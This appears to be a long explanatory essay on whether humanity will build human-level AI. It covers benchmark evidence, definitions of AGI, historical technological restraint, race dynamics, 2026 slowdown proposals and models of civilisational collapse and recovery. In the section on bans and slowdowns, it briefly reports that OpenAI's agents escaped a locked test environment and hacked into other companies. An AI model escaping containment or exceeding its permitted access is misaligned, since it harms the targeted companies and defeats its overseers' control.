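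Another test is ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model, reports a score of 99.9 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compares this result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that ARC Prize doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Both cautions are reasonable, but neither explains how a system that could only repeat its training data would learn to solve new environments.

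Paid freelance work is messier than a game or a proof, so it comes closer to the conditions that Landgrebe and Smith care about. But it is more vulnerable to contamination, because any fixed set of projects could leak or become a target for developers. Human judges can also mistake polish for quality. The theorem and the freelance projects complement each other, because copying can't explain the theorem and the projects aren't confined to fixed rules. Together they make it very unlikely that contamination explains most of the recent progress. They don't show that models can handle every novel situation, and the tests by Epoch and METR suggest that models can't yet.

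### Whether human-level AI already exists

Some researchers think humanity has already built human-level AI, which would confirm the conclusion of the argument from human existence. Chen and colleagues argued this in *Nature* in February 2026, and Marcus disputed it. Later models have made the dispute harder to settle because their abilities are more impressive but still obviously uneven.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. To test whether Fable 5.2 met this definition, he gave it some difficult projects. It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on the first try, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. It also chose a research question in his field, found the data and wrote a paper. The paper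 found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17 per cent without a comparable rise in later business activity. On a first read, Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it was 182 pages long because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

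Fable's mistakes were mostly errors of taste. When asked to recreate a famously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, it first produced an accurate but joyless website, and then a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of receiving feedback but did not detect any of them on its own. Mollick described Fable as "almost" AGI.

Other definitions lead to different verdicts on the same systems.

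| Standard | Do AI systems meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Generally intelligent by reasonable standards (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, they argue |
| At least as intelligent as an average person (Chalmers) | Arguably, despite failures on some easy visual tasks |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer (One Useful Thing) | Almost |
| As good as people at virtually any cognitive task | No |
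| A set of systems that together reach the human level at virtually all tasks (AI Impacts) | No |
| Able to learn anything that any other agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | No, but people don't meet it either |

In this debate, human-level AI usually means the fourth standard, which current systems don't yet meet because of their failures at research judgement and simple visual questions. "Virtually any" allows a few exceptions, but deciding what is worth doing is part of too many jobs to count as one. Other companies' models are uneven in the same way. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In the same piece, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the model surpasses top human intelligence in *some* domains, which is compatible with Zvi's description.

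*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) calls such comparisons a category error. It argues that human intelligence belongs to groups, depends on having a body and builds on many generations of shared work, while AI systems process information in isolation. This is largely right about where human abilities come from, and it resembles AI Impacts' decision to treat the whole population as the example of human-level intelligence. But a standard based on performance measures only whether the work is as good. AI systems are also less isolated than the paper suggests, since Fable used other agents as critics and fact-checkers when it built the Auden site.

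About 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. A system that wrote excellent contracts in English but poor ones in most other languages would not match what people can collectively do, even if it scored very well on tests in English.

### What would be left for the brain to prove

Suppose machines came to match people at most cognitive tasks but not all. For the tasks machines could do, they would be better examples than people, because people built them and know what they cost. The human brain would matter as an existence proof only for the remaining tasks.

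How much the human example adds to the argument depends on why machines still fail at some tasks. If a model can count mugs in most pictures but not all, the obvious conclusion is that it needs better vision, and the fact that people can count mugs adds little. The human example would matter more if the missing ability were one that no machine had ever shown to any degree. Humans would then be the only evidence that a physical system could have it, and the case for building it would again depend on the arguments from emulation and evolution.

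Success at most tasks would also be a less reliable guide to the rest than it seems. If machines could do 950 tasks on a list of 1,000, it wouldn't follow that each of the other 50 had a 95 per cent chance of being achievable, because those 50 wouldn't be a random sample. They would be the tasks on which every method so far had failed. The human brain, by contrast, is equally good evidence that the easy tasks and the hard ones are achievable, because people already do both.

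The hardest tasks for AI may be those that rely on practical skill. Landgrebe and Smith think that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, so no relevant training data could ever exist. An experienced nurse, for instance, may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain how they know. Even if such skills can't be learned from written records, nurses prove that a physical system can learn them through practice, though engineers may not know how to build one that does. Early signs suggest that the lack of data may be less of an obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier models at controlling robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training.

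## Whether people will build what they are able to build

Step 4 is the claim that if people are able to build human-level AI, they will eventually choose to. Several companies are already trying, but they could still give up or be stopped.

### Defeaters

Chalmers assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Two kinds of defeater could therefore stop people from building human-level AI even if they are able to. Motivational defeaters include indifference and a decision that human-level AI would be bad. Situational defeaters include disasters, which belong to step 5, and shortages of resources. A ban is motivational for the government that imposes it, which doesn't want the AI built, but situational for a researcher who would like to build it.

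Chalmers admits that the line between an unfavourable circumstance and a missing capacity is blurred. If the world never had enough electricity to run a human-level AI, someone could say either that circumstances had prevented people from building it or that people had never been able to build it. Step 3 would fail under the second description.

Chalmers predicts human-level AI only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing of this kind interferes. Someone could accept this conditional prediction and still think human-level AI unlikely. If they were 95 per cent sure of it but saw only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding defeaters, they would put the probability of human-level AI at 47.5 per cent, plus whatever chance they gave to AI arriving after a defeater had passed.

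Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops people from using a capacity they have. The difficulty of building AI is therefore not a defeater, and his claim would be false if well-funded researchers worked undisturbed for ten thousand years and never succeeded. This is his answer to the objection that the qualification makes the claim trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it.

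The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that a defeater is predictable. *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013) argues that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, superintelligent machines would probably exist already. We would then probably be living in a simulation run by them, and they would be likely to destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Prinz adds that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first anyway. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations unobserved, to gather statistics, and would have little to fear from those. He says "perhaps so, perhaps not" about the ordinary disasters, and is content to claim that we will build superintelligent machines if no defeater occurs.

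That is a fair reply for Chalmers, who set out to prove only the conditional. Anyone who concludes that humanity *will* build human-level AI also needs evidence that no defeaters will prevent it. Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI can't rule defeaters out, so this evidence has to come from economics, politics and history.

### The technological completion conjecture

One general reason to expect that no refusal will last is the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

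Bostrom argues that decisions about research affect the order in which capabilities arrive more than which ones eventually arrive. A neglected capability may be reached by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Similarly, he says of forecasting in general that we may be able to predict that a traveller will have arrived after five hours even if we can't predict where she will be after one.

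Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never achieve it, however long they try, which for human-level AI would be a failure of step 3. Or people might be able to develop the necessary technology but never do so, even though research continues, which would be a failure of step 4. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop.

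The conjecture therefore can't prove step 4, because for AI it already includes a claim very close to that step. The support for step 4 comes from Bostrom's reasons, which are weaker against a deliberate ban than against neglect. General progress makes a neglected technology easier to develop, but people who fear a technology can tighten the rules as it gets easier. Bostrom also notes that having a capability doesn't mean using it, so a civilisation might know how to build human-level AI and never do it.

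Evidence against the conjecture would be a case in which many groups could have obtained an important capability, but all of them refused it for centuries while the technology around it advanced. No such case is well known, but modern science is only a few centuries old, so there has hardly been time for one.

### The incentives

AI Impacts argues that developers would have a financial incentive to build human-level AI. AI that could do most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, where people earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. This value gives developers a reason to build it only if they can keep enough of it for themselves. AI Impacts expects them to keep a substantial share, as makers of other commercial software do. But it calls this step in the argument "relatively uncertain", because social or legal consequences could cancel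 out the profits, and it concludes only that such AI "seems likely" to be created.

Four years later, there is little doubt that developers expect to profit. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the Common Dreams opinion piece that gives these figures, warns that such commitments are a powerful incentive against any pause.

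Investors may still lose interest if the returns disappoint. This happened in past periods known as AI winters, but investment recovered each time. A loss of interest is unlikely to prevent human-level AI permanently, because it ends as soon as someone has a promising new idea. A refusal to build it for safety or ethical reasons could last longer, since better technology may strengthen those reasons.

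### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, human cloning and fracking.

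Her colleagues have studied resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them.

Geoengineering has the most money at stake. One example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have held it back mainly by opposing research, including small experiments. The countries with the most to gain then cite the lack of research as a reason not to proceed. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the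 proposal to 1974 and the end of the scientific taboo on it to 2006. A small community had maintained the taboo, and one respected member, the editor of a major climate journal, was enough to end it. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, though opposition to experiments continued.

Voters and governments have limited the use of nuclear power. Local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. These decisions also slowed the technology's progress, because engineers learn to build reactors cheaply by building them. But France kept building plants, so a prediction in 1940 that humanity would one day use some nuclear power would have been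 right.

The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until after several vaccines were approved. Ethics boards, which American law has required since 1974, are blamed when a trial goes wrong but not for the deaths that a blocked trial would have prevented. Even so, researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

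All three cases show that social norms can outweigh very large incentives for decades, but AI Impacts doubts how far they apply to AI. It was often unclear who could have profited in these cases. Pfizer might not have sold more vaccine by finishing a month earlier, whereas AI companies can charge for what they make. The taboo on geoengineering also took hold while the field was tiny, but AI already has many researchers whose careers depend on it. AI development is also harder to monitor than nuclear development, because inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, while a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine.

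### Whether competition makes restraint impossible

In 2026, the usual argument against restraint is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that think they may need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone.

Grace questions this with a simple game. Two players own ten units each and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that both players lose everything if anyone builds. The table gives one player's expected gain or loss.

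| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None | Build: −1. Hold back: −10 | Build: +9. Hold back: 0 |
| 50% | Build: −6. Hold back: −10 | Build: −1. Hold back: 0 |
| 100% | Build: −11. Hold back: −10 | Build: −11. Hold back: 0 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, each player does better by building whatever the other does, as in a classic arms race. If building means certain destruction, it is never better. At a 50 per cent risk, each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to change. With these payoffs, if the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when the risk is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, the threshold is 90 per cent.

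Grace invented the numbers, but her point doesn't depend on their exact values. The existence of a competitor doesn't automatically make it rational to race. Restraint doesn't always require a treaty, either. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to, and if people became convinced that a kind of AI would kill its makers, they would need little further persuasion not to build it.

Over long periods, though, the game makes restraint look less likely to last. Players act on their own estimates of the risk, so if many groups are able to build human-level AI, the most optimistic one may build it even if the others would not. Successful safety research would also remove the main reason for holding back, since people who refuse to build it because it is unsafe may well agree to once it is safe.

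### Delay and permanent refusal

Most historical examples of restraint were only delays. The taboo on geoengineering research ended after about three decades. So did an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that Grace says kills 500,000 people a year. A delay of that length would matter enormously to people alive today, but it would not affect whether human-level AI ever exists.

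For human-level AI never to exist, every group able to build it would have to refrain, or be stopped, in every later generation. A single lapse would be enough to produce it, provided the lapse lasted long enough to finish the work. Unless the chance of a lapse in each generation keeps shrinking, the total chance adds up over the centuries.

A prediction that nobody will ever use a technology fails if even one person uses it, as happened with human gene editing. Countries with very different cultures have discouraged people from genetically altering their children, although, as Grace remarks, doing so might make those countries more competitive. A researcher in China edited children's genes anyway and went to prison, but the practice hasn't spread, so the restraint has worked well as a policy.

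Restraint might be harder to break in AI, because one rogue scientist can't currently build a frontier model in secret. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three AI Impacts cases, argues that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping the spread of a technology that already exists. Innovation needs educated people, available capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that defy international rules seldom attract it. A ban might therefore need the firm support of only a few rich countries. This is a good argument that a ban could hold for decades, but it is weaker over centuries, because more countries may become rich and inventive, and much of what a developer would need to know is already public.

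A more ambitious reply is that institutions could make restraint permanent. All the major powers might agree to control the production of advanced chips and inspect every large data centre, or a stable world government might do this alone. Such an order would have to last only as long as there were people able to build human-level AI. Each generation could teach the next why the rule exists, as societies have taught some moral prohibitions for thousands of years.

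Nothing in physics or economics rules out a permanent ban on human-level AI, so step 4 isn't certain. But governments and treaties rarely last even a few centuries, and a ban would have to survive wars, revolutions and changes of opinion without lapsing long enough for anyone to finish the work. If computers and algorithms kept improving, smaller and smaller groups could do what now takes a huge company, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor almost everyone or restrict ordinary computing too. They would probably want very capable AI to help with the monitoring, which would tempt them to build the kind of AI they were supposed to prevent.

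### Bans and slowdowns proposed since 2025

Few recent proposals to restrain AI would be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. It would therefore be a delay of unknown length, and would become permanent only if one of those conditions could never be met.

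The statement also concerned superintelligence, which goes beyond the human level. A government could in principle ban superintelligence and allow human-level AI, but the two may be hard to separate if, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, the first system to match people in their strongest subjects is far ahead of them in others.

In July 2026, people at the AI companies themselves raised the idea of slowing down. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives also signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

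The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* emphasises that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. As in Grace's game, their main worry was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

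Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called for the slowdown itself. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of rival companies supported him, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

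On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements, including compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this leads other companies to race too.

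The proposal closest to a permanent refusal is a bill from the American politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI for good. Even if it passed, it would bind only one country, and a later Congress could repeal it. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in reply to a call for an international treaty, describes such solutions as unrealistic and ineffectual, and warns that holding back AI could deprive people of tools against pandemics and other disasters. If many people continue to believe that, it will be hard to permanently remove the motive to build.

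### Who benefits from calling AI inevitable

Some critics think the belief that nobody can stop AI mainly benefits the companies selling it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that once people accept AI as unstoppable, questions about evidence, cost and accountability start to sound like resistance to progress. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to treating technical advance as practically a law of nature, and sees this view as part of the industry's success in setting the terms of debate.

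Companies gain from the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, but that doesn't make it false. A better reason for concern is that the belief can help bring about what it predicts. A company that is sure its rivals will build human-level AI has little reason to hold back, and its efforts then convince its rivals that it will build too. In Grace's game at 50 per cent, two players will both build if each expects the other to, but would both hold back if they trusted each other more. In November 2026 even Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

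Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future are often philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. The history of technological restraint supports this, because people can agree on every date and still disagree about what the history means. For example, 32 years without geoengineering research can be read as proof that scientists can leave a valuable technology alone, or as proof that a taboo eventually breaks.

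The second reading has the advantage on whether human-level AI will ever exist, because step 4 requires only that someone break the taboo. But it doesn't support the companies' stronger suggestion that the technology has to arrive soon, or that they should build it. Step 4 could still be true if people postponed human-level AI for a century and decided who may build it and under what rules.

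## Civilisational collapse and other interruptions of progress

Even if people are able and willing to build human-level AI, something could stop them before they finish. Step 5 is the claim that the capacity for research will last, or recover, for long enough. The best-known defence of this claim is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris. He asked what could stop people from improving their machines, suggested a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, and concluded that "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it". Harris (2015) had already written, in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, that computers will keep getting better "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

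If survivors rebuilt civilisation after a collapse, the collapse would only delay AI. Harris allows for this by saying that the disaster would have to stop progress permanently. But he is wrong that only a disaster could prevent human-level AI. He argues that any rate of progress will eventually get us there. That is true if yearly gains stay about the same size, but they can shrink. Suppose AI improves by 10 points this year, 9 the next and 8.1 the year after, with each gain a tenth smaller than the one before. It will improve every year forever but never gain more than 100 points in total. If the human level is 120 points away, AI will never reach it, even if civilisation never collapses.

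### Which interruptions are final

Extinction would prevent humanity from ever building human-level AI. A civilisational collapse, meaning a loss of population, institutions and industry large enough to halt advanced research worldwide, would do so only if civilisation never recovered. People might then live as farmers or hunters for hundreds of thousands of years without building a computer. If civilisation did recover, the collapse would only have delayed human-level AI. Stagnation, in which research slows without a collapse, would also only delay it, unless the stagnation was permanent and began before people knew enough to build human-level AI.

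In theory, civilisation could also keep collapsing and recovering forever. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, whatever its institutions, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. He expects that, over many cycles, one civilisation would avoid collapse or one collapse would cause extinction. The cycle would prevent human-level AI only if every civilisation collapsed before building it. Ours already has machines that do much of what people do, so later ones would have to collapse at about our current stage or earlier.

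### A simple model

A simple model shows how collapses affect the chance that humanity eventually builds human-level AI. Suppose that in each year of active research, someone builds it with probability *p*, and civilisation collapses first with probability *c*. After a collapse, civilisation recovers with probability *r*, and research starts again with the same *p* and *c*.

Let *P* be the chance that someone eventually succeeds. The first of these events to happen is a success with probability p/(p + c), and a collapse with probability c/(p + c). After a collapse, the chance of eventual success is *rP*, because a recovered civilisation faces the same odds as the original one. So

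P = p/(p + c) + rP × c/(p + c),

which simplifies to

P = p / (p + c(1 − r)).

The term *c(1 − r)* is the yearly chance of a collapse from which nobody recovers. If *p* is 1 per cent, *c* is 0.2 per cent (on average, one collapse every 500 years of research) and *r* is 90 per cent, then *P* is 0.01/0.0102, or about 98 per cent.

Collapses make much more difference to the date. If each recovery takes *T* years, the mean wait in the cases that end in success is

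(1 + crT) / (p + c(1 − r)).

With no collapses, the mean wait is 100 years. With the figures above and recoveries of 1,000 years, it is about 275 years. This increase in the mean exaggerates the effect on a typical future. About 85 per cent of the successes come before any collapse, so the median wait rises only from 69 years to 74. The other 15 per cent take more than 1,000 years and pull up the mean, as a few lucky players did in the coin-toss wager.

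The table shows what happens with other figures, again with recoveries of 1,000 years.

| Success per year (*p*) | Collapse per year (*c*) | Chance of recovery (*r*) | Eventual success | Mean wait, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | n/a | 100% | 100 years |
| 1% | 0.2% | 90% | 98% | 275 years |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0 | 83% | 83 years |
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 91% | 910 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 67% | 400 years |
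| 0.1% | 0.2% | 90% | 83% | 2,300 years |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 90% | 33% | 9,300 years |

The average wait is shortest when civilisation cannot recover from collapse, because slow attempts then all fail and are left out of the average. The last two rows show that collapse is most dangerous when AI is very hard to build, since civilisation must then get through many collapses before anyone succeeds. The safety of step 5 therefore depends partly on how hard step 3 is.

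### Where the model fails

The model assumes that *p* is constant and above zero, but *p* is zero if human-level AI is impossible to build. The formula gives 98 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of that value, and otherwise thinks *p* is zero, should put the chance of success at 0.8 × 98 per cent, or about 78 per cent. Averaging the two values first and putting 0.8 per cent into the formula would wrongly give about 96 per cent. A longer period allows for uncertainty about when someone will build human-level AI, but it doesn't reduce the 20 per cent chance that nobody can.

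The chance of success could also fall over time, for example because researchers have used up the easy ideas or lost their funding. If *p* starts at *p₀* and decays exponentially with a time constant of *τ* years, the chance of ever succeeding, with no collapses at all, is

1 − e^(−p₀τ).

If the annual probability *p* of building human-level AI starts at 1 per cent and decays exponentially with a time constant of 50 years, the probability of ever building it is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. Humanity would therefore probably never build it, even if civilisation lasted forever. At present *p* seems to be rising, given how quickly AI systems have improved, but nobody can be sure that it will keep rising.

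The chance of collapse may not be constant either. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues, 2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states with methods biologists use to study death rates. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. For a global civilisation, *c* might also depend on *p*, because the science that brings AI closer could make it easier to design a deadly virus.

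Recovery might become harder each time, as survivors use up fuel and metals that earlier people left behind. Suppose *r* drops from 90 per cent for the first collapse to 50 per cent for every later one. With *p* at 1 per cent and *c* at 0.2 per cent, this lowers the chance of success only from 98 to 97 per cent, because a second collapse is unlikely to come before success. With *p* at 0.1 per cent and the same *c*, the chance falls from 83 to 63 per cent.

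### How likely extinction is

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, concludes that killing everyone would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. The evidence about natural causes is the strongest. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, the philosopher Toby Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to calculate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they put it below 1 in 870,000. Nobody could observe their own species' extinction, so these records are subject to a selection effect too, but the three researchers considered it unlikely to change these limits much.

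Humanity's survival of past volcanic eruptions is no evidence about whether it would survive engineered viruses. Bostrom collected several estimates of the total risk. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought it had no better than an even chance of surviving this century. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to put the chance of an "existential disaster", which includes extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, below 25 per cent. But he warned that published estimates may be skewed upwards, because people who think the danger is serious are more likely to write books about it.

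In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. The largest part of that risk, about one in ten, comes from AI that people fail to control. An AI able to destroy humanity would very probably have reached the human level first, so that disaster would confirm the prediction that people will build human-level AI. The threat to step 5 comes mainly from Ord's other risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which add up to less than one in ten. These figures are personal judgements, and those for the human-made risks could easily be several times too high or too low.

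### What past collapses can show

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp covers the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that states and empires become fragile as their elites take more and more from everyone else, and that many ordinary people were healthier and freer after these states fell. He expects the next collapse to be far worse because states now form one interconnected system, several have nuclear weapons, and most people no longer know how to feed themselves.

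The many recoveries in history all followed local collapses, as Bostrom points out. When the western Roman Empire fell, civilisation continued in Constantinople, Persia, India and China. Civilisation has never collapsed everywhere, so we cannot directly estimate either *c* or *r* for a global collapse from history. Bostrom nevertheless finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but that would permanently prevent rebuilding.

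Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill are also optimistic about recovery. Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without ending European civilisation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a global collapse at about 95 per cent if survivors have easily accessible fossil fuels and about 90 per cent if they don't. One of his examples is Hiroshima, whose population returned to its earlier level a little over a decade after the atomic bomb. But survivors of a global collapse would lack the outside help that Hiroshima had from the rest of Japan.

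Their disagreement with Kemp arises partly because they estimate different things. Kemp is mainly concerned with how likely a global collapse is and how much suffering it would cause, while MacAskill estimates what would happen afterwards. Someone could accept both Kemp's pessimism about the chance of collapse, *c*, and MacAskill's optimism about the chance of recovery, *r*. If collapses happened once a century on average and each had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by recovery, a civilisation with a 1 per cent yearly chance of building human-level AI would still build it 91 per cent of the time, though after a long wait.

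### How survivors might rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has studied what would happen to the survivors of a collapse. In one article, she examines whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, leaving aside how likely the collapse is. She calls the work a first step, not a decisive one. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2021), she argued that catastrophes usually spare some regions and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the interview, remarks that no university has a department for studying such disasters, so there is little other research to check her conclusions against.

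Rodriguez has also estimated how long it would take to rebuild industry if survivors had to start again as hunter-gatherers. She expects farming to return quickly, because people in several regions invented it separately once the climate settled after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It may have needed unusual luck, or trade and travel may have spread the first industrial country's methods before anyone else could invent them independently. Mills and colleagues raised the same problem about evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once.

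Some historians think Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising long before Britain did. Song engineers had blast furnaces, printing with type, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Others think Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention was very rare. To cover both views, Rodriguez assumes that the average wait from farming to industry is about 10,000 years if our history was typical, and about 90,000 years if only one history in ten would have industrialised as soon as ours did.

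She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than their ancestors. They would have scrap metal, machines to copy and some of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of which are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war. She multiplies several such factors and concludes that recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. It would therefore take 100 to 3,700 years in her main estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one.

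Most of the speed-up comes from Rodriguez's guess, which she calls very speculative, that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for science, would make recovery five to ten times faster. Her other factors multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, so without this one, recovery could take longer than the original process did. People have also lost skills despite having something to copy. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. However, the Romans hadn't left them thousands of libraries with printed instructions, which survivors of a modern collapse might have.

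Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent, by which she means the chance that natural disasters won't wipe out the survivors before they have had time to industrialise, given a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. She assumes that they will industrialise if they survive, which is the point in dispute. She has since become somewhat less optimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time.

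### Rebuilding without easy coal

Scarcer fuel is the strongest reason to think that the second attempt might fail where the first succeeded. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. Lewis Dartnell, who advised Rodriguez on her research and wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilisation, has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be, at the least, very difficult.

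An average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, roughly the work of 14 horses pulling day and night. Survivors of a collapse could get some of their energy from water wheels, windmills and wood. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and can replace it in making steel, but growing enough trees takes a lot of land that people may need for food. If output grew no faster than the population, most people would stay close to subsistence and few could spend their time on research.

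Other shortages look easier to overcome. Ruined cities would contain more refined metal than most mines. Pyrite, a common mineral, could supply the sulphur survivors would need to make acids. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap. An American machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Small groups can therefore restore individual technologies, but these examples don't show that they could restore an economy.

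Dartnell, MacAskill and Rodriguez agree that losing easy fossil fuels would slow recovery, and disagree mostly about how much it would reduce the chance of recovery. MacAskill's estimate of about five percentage points may be too low, since nobody has ever industrialised without fossil fuels. But the shortage would have to be permanent to prevent recovery, and survivors would have thousands of years to find a way around it. They would also know that electricity and computers were possible, which the first inventors didn't.

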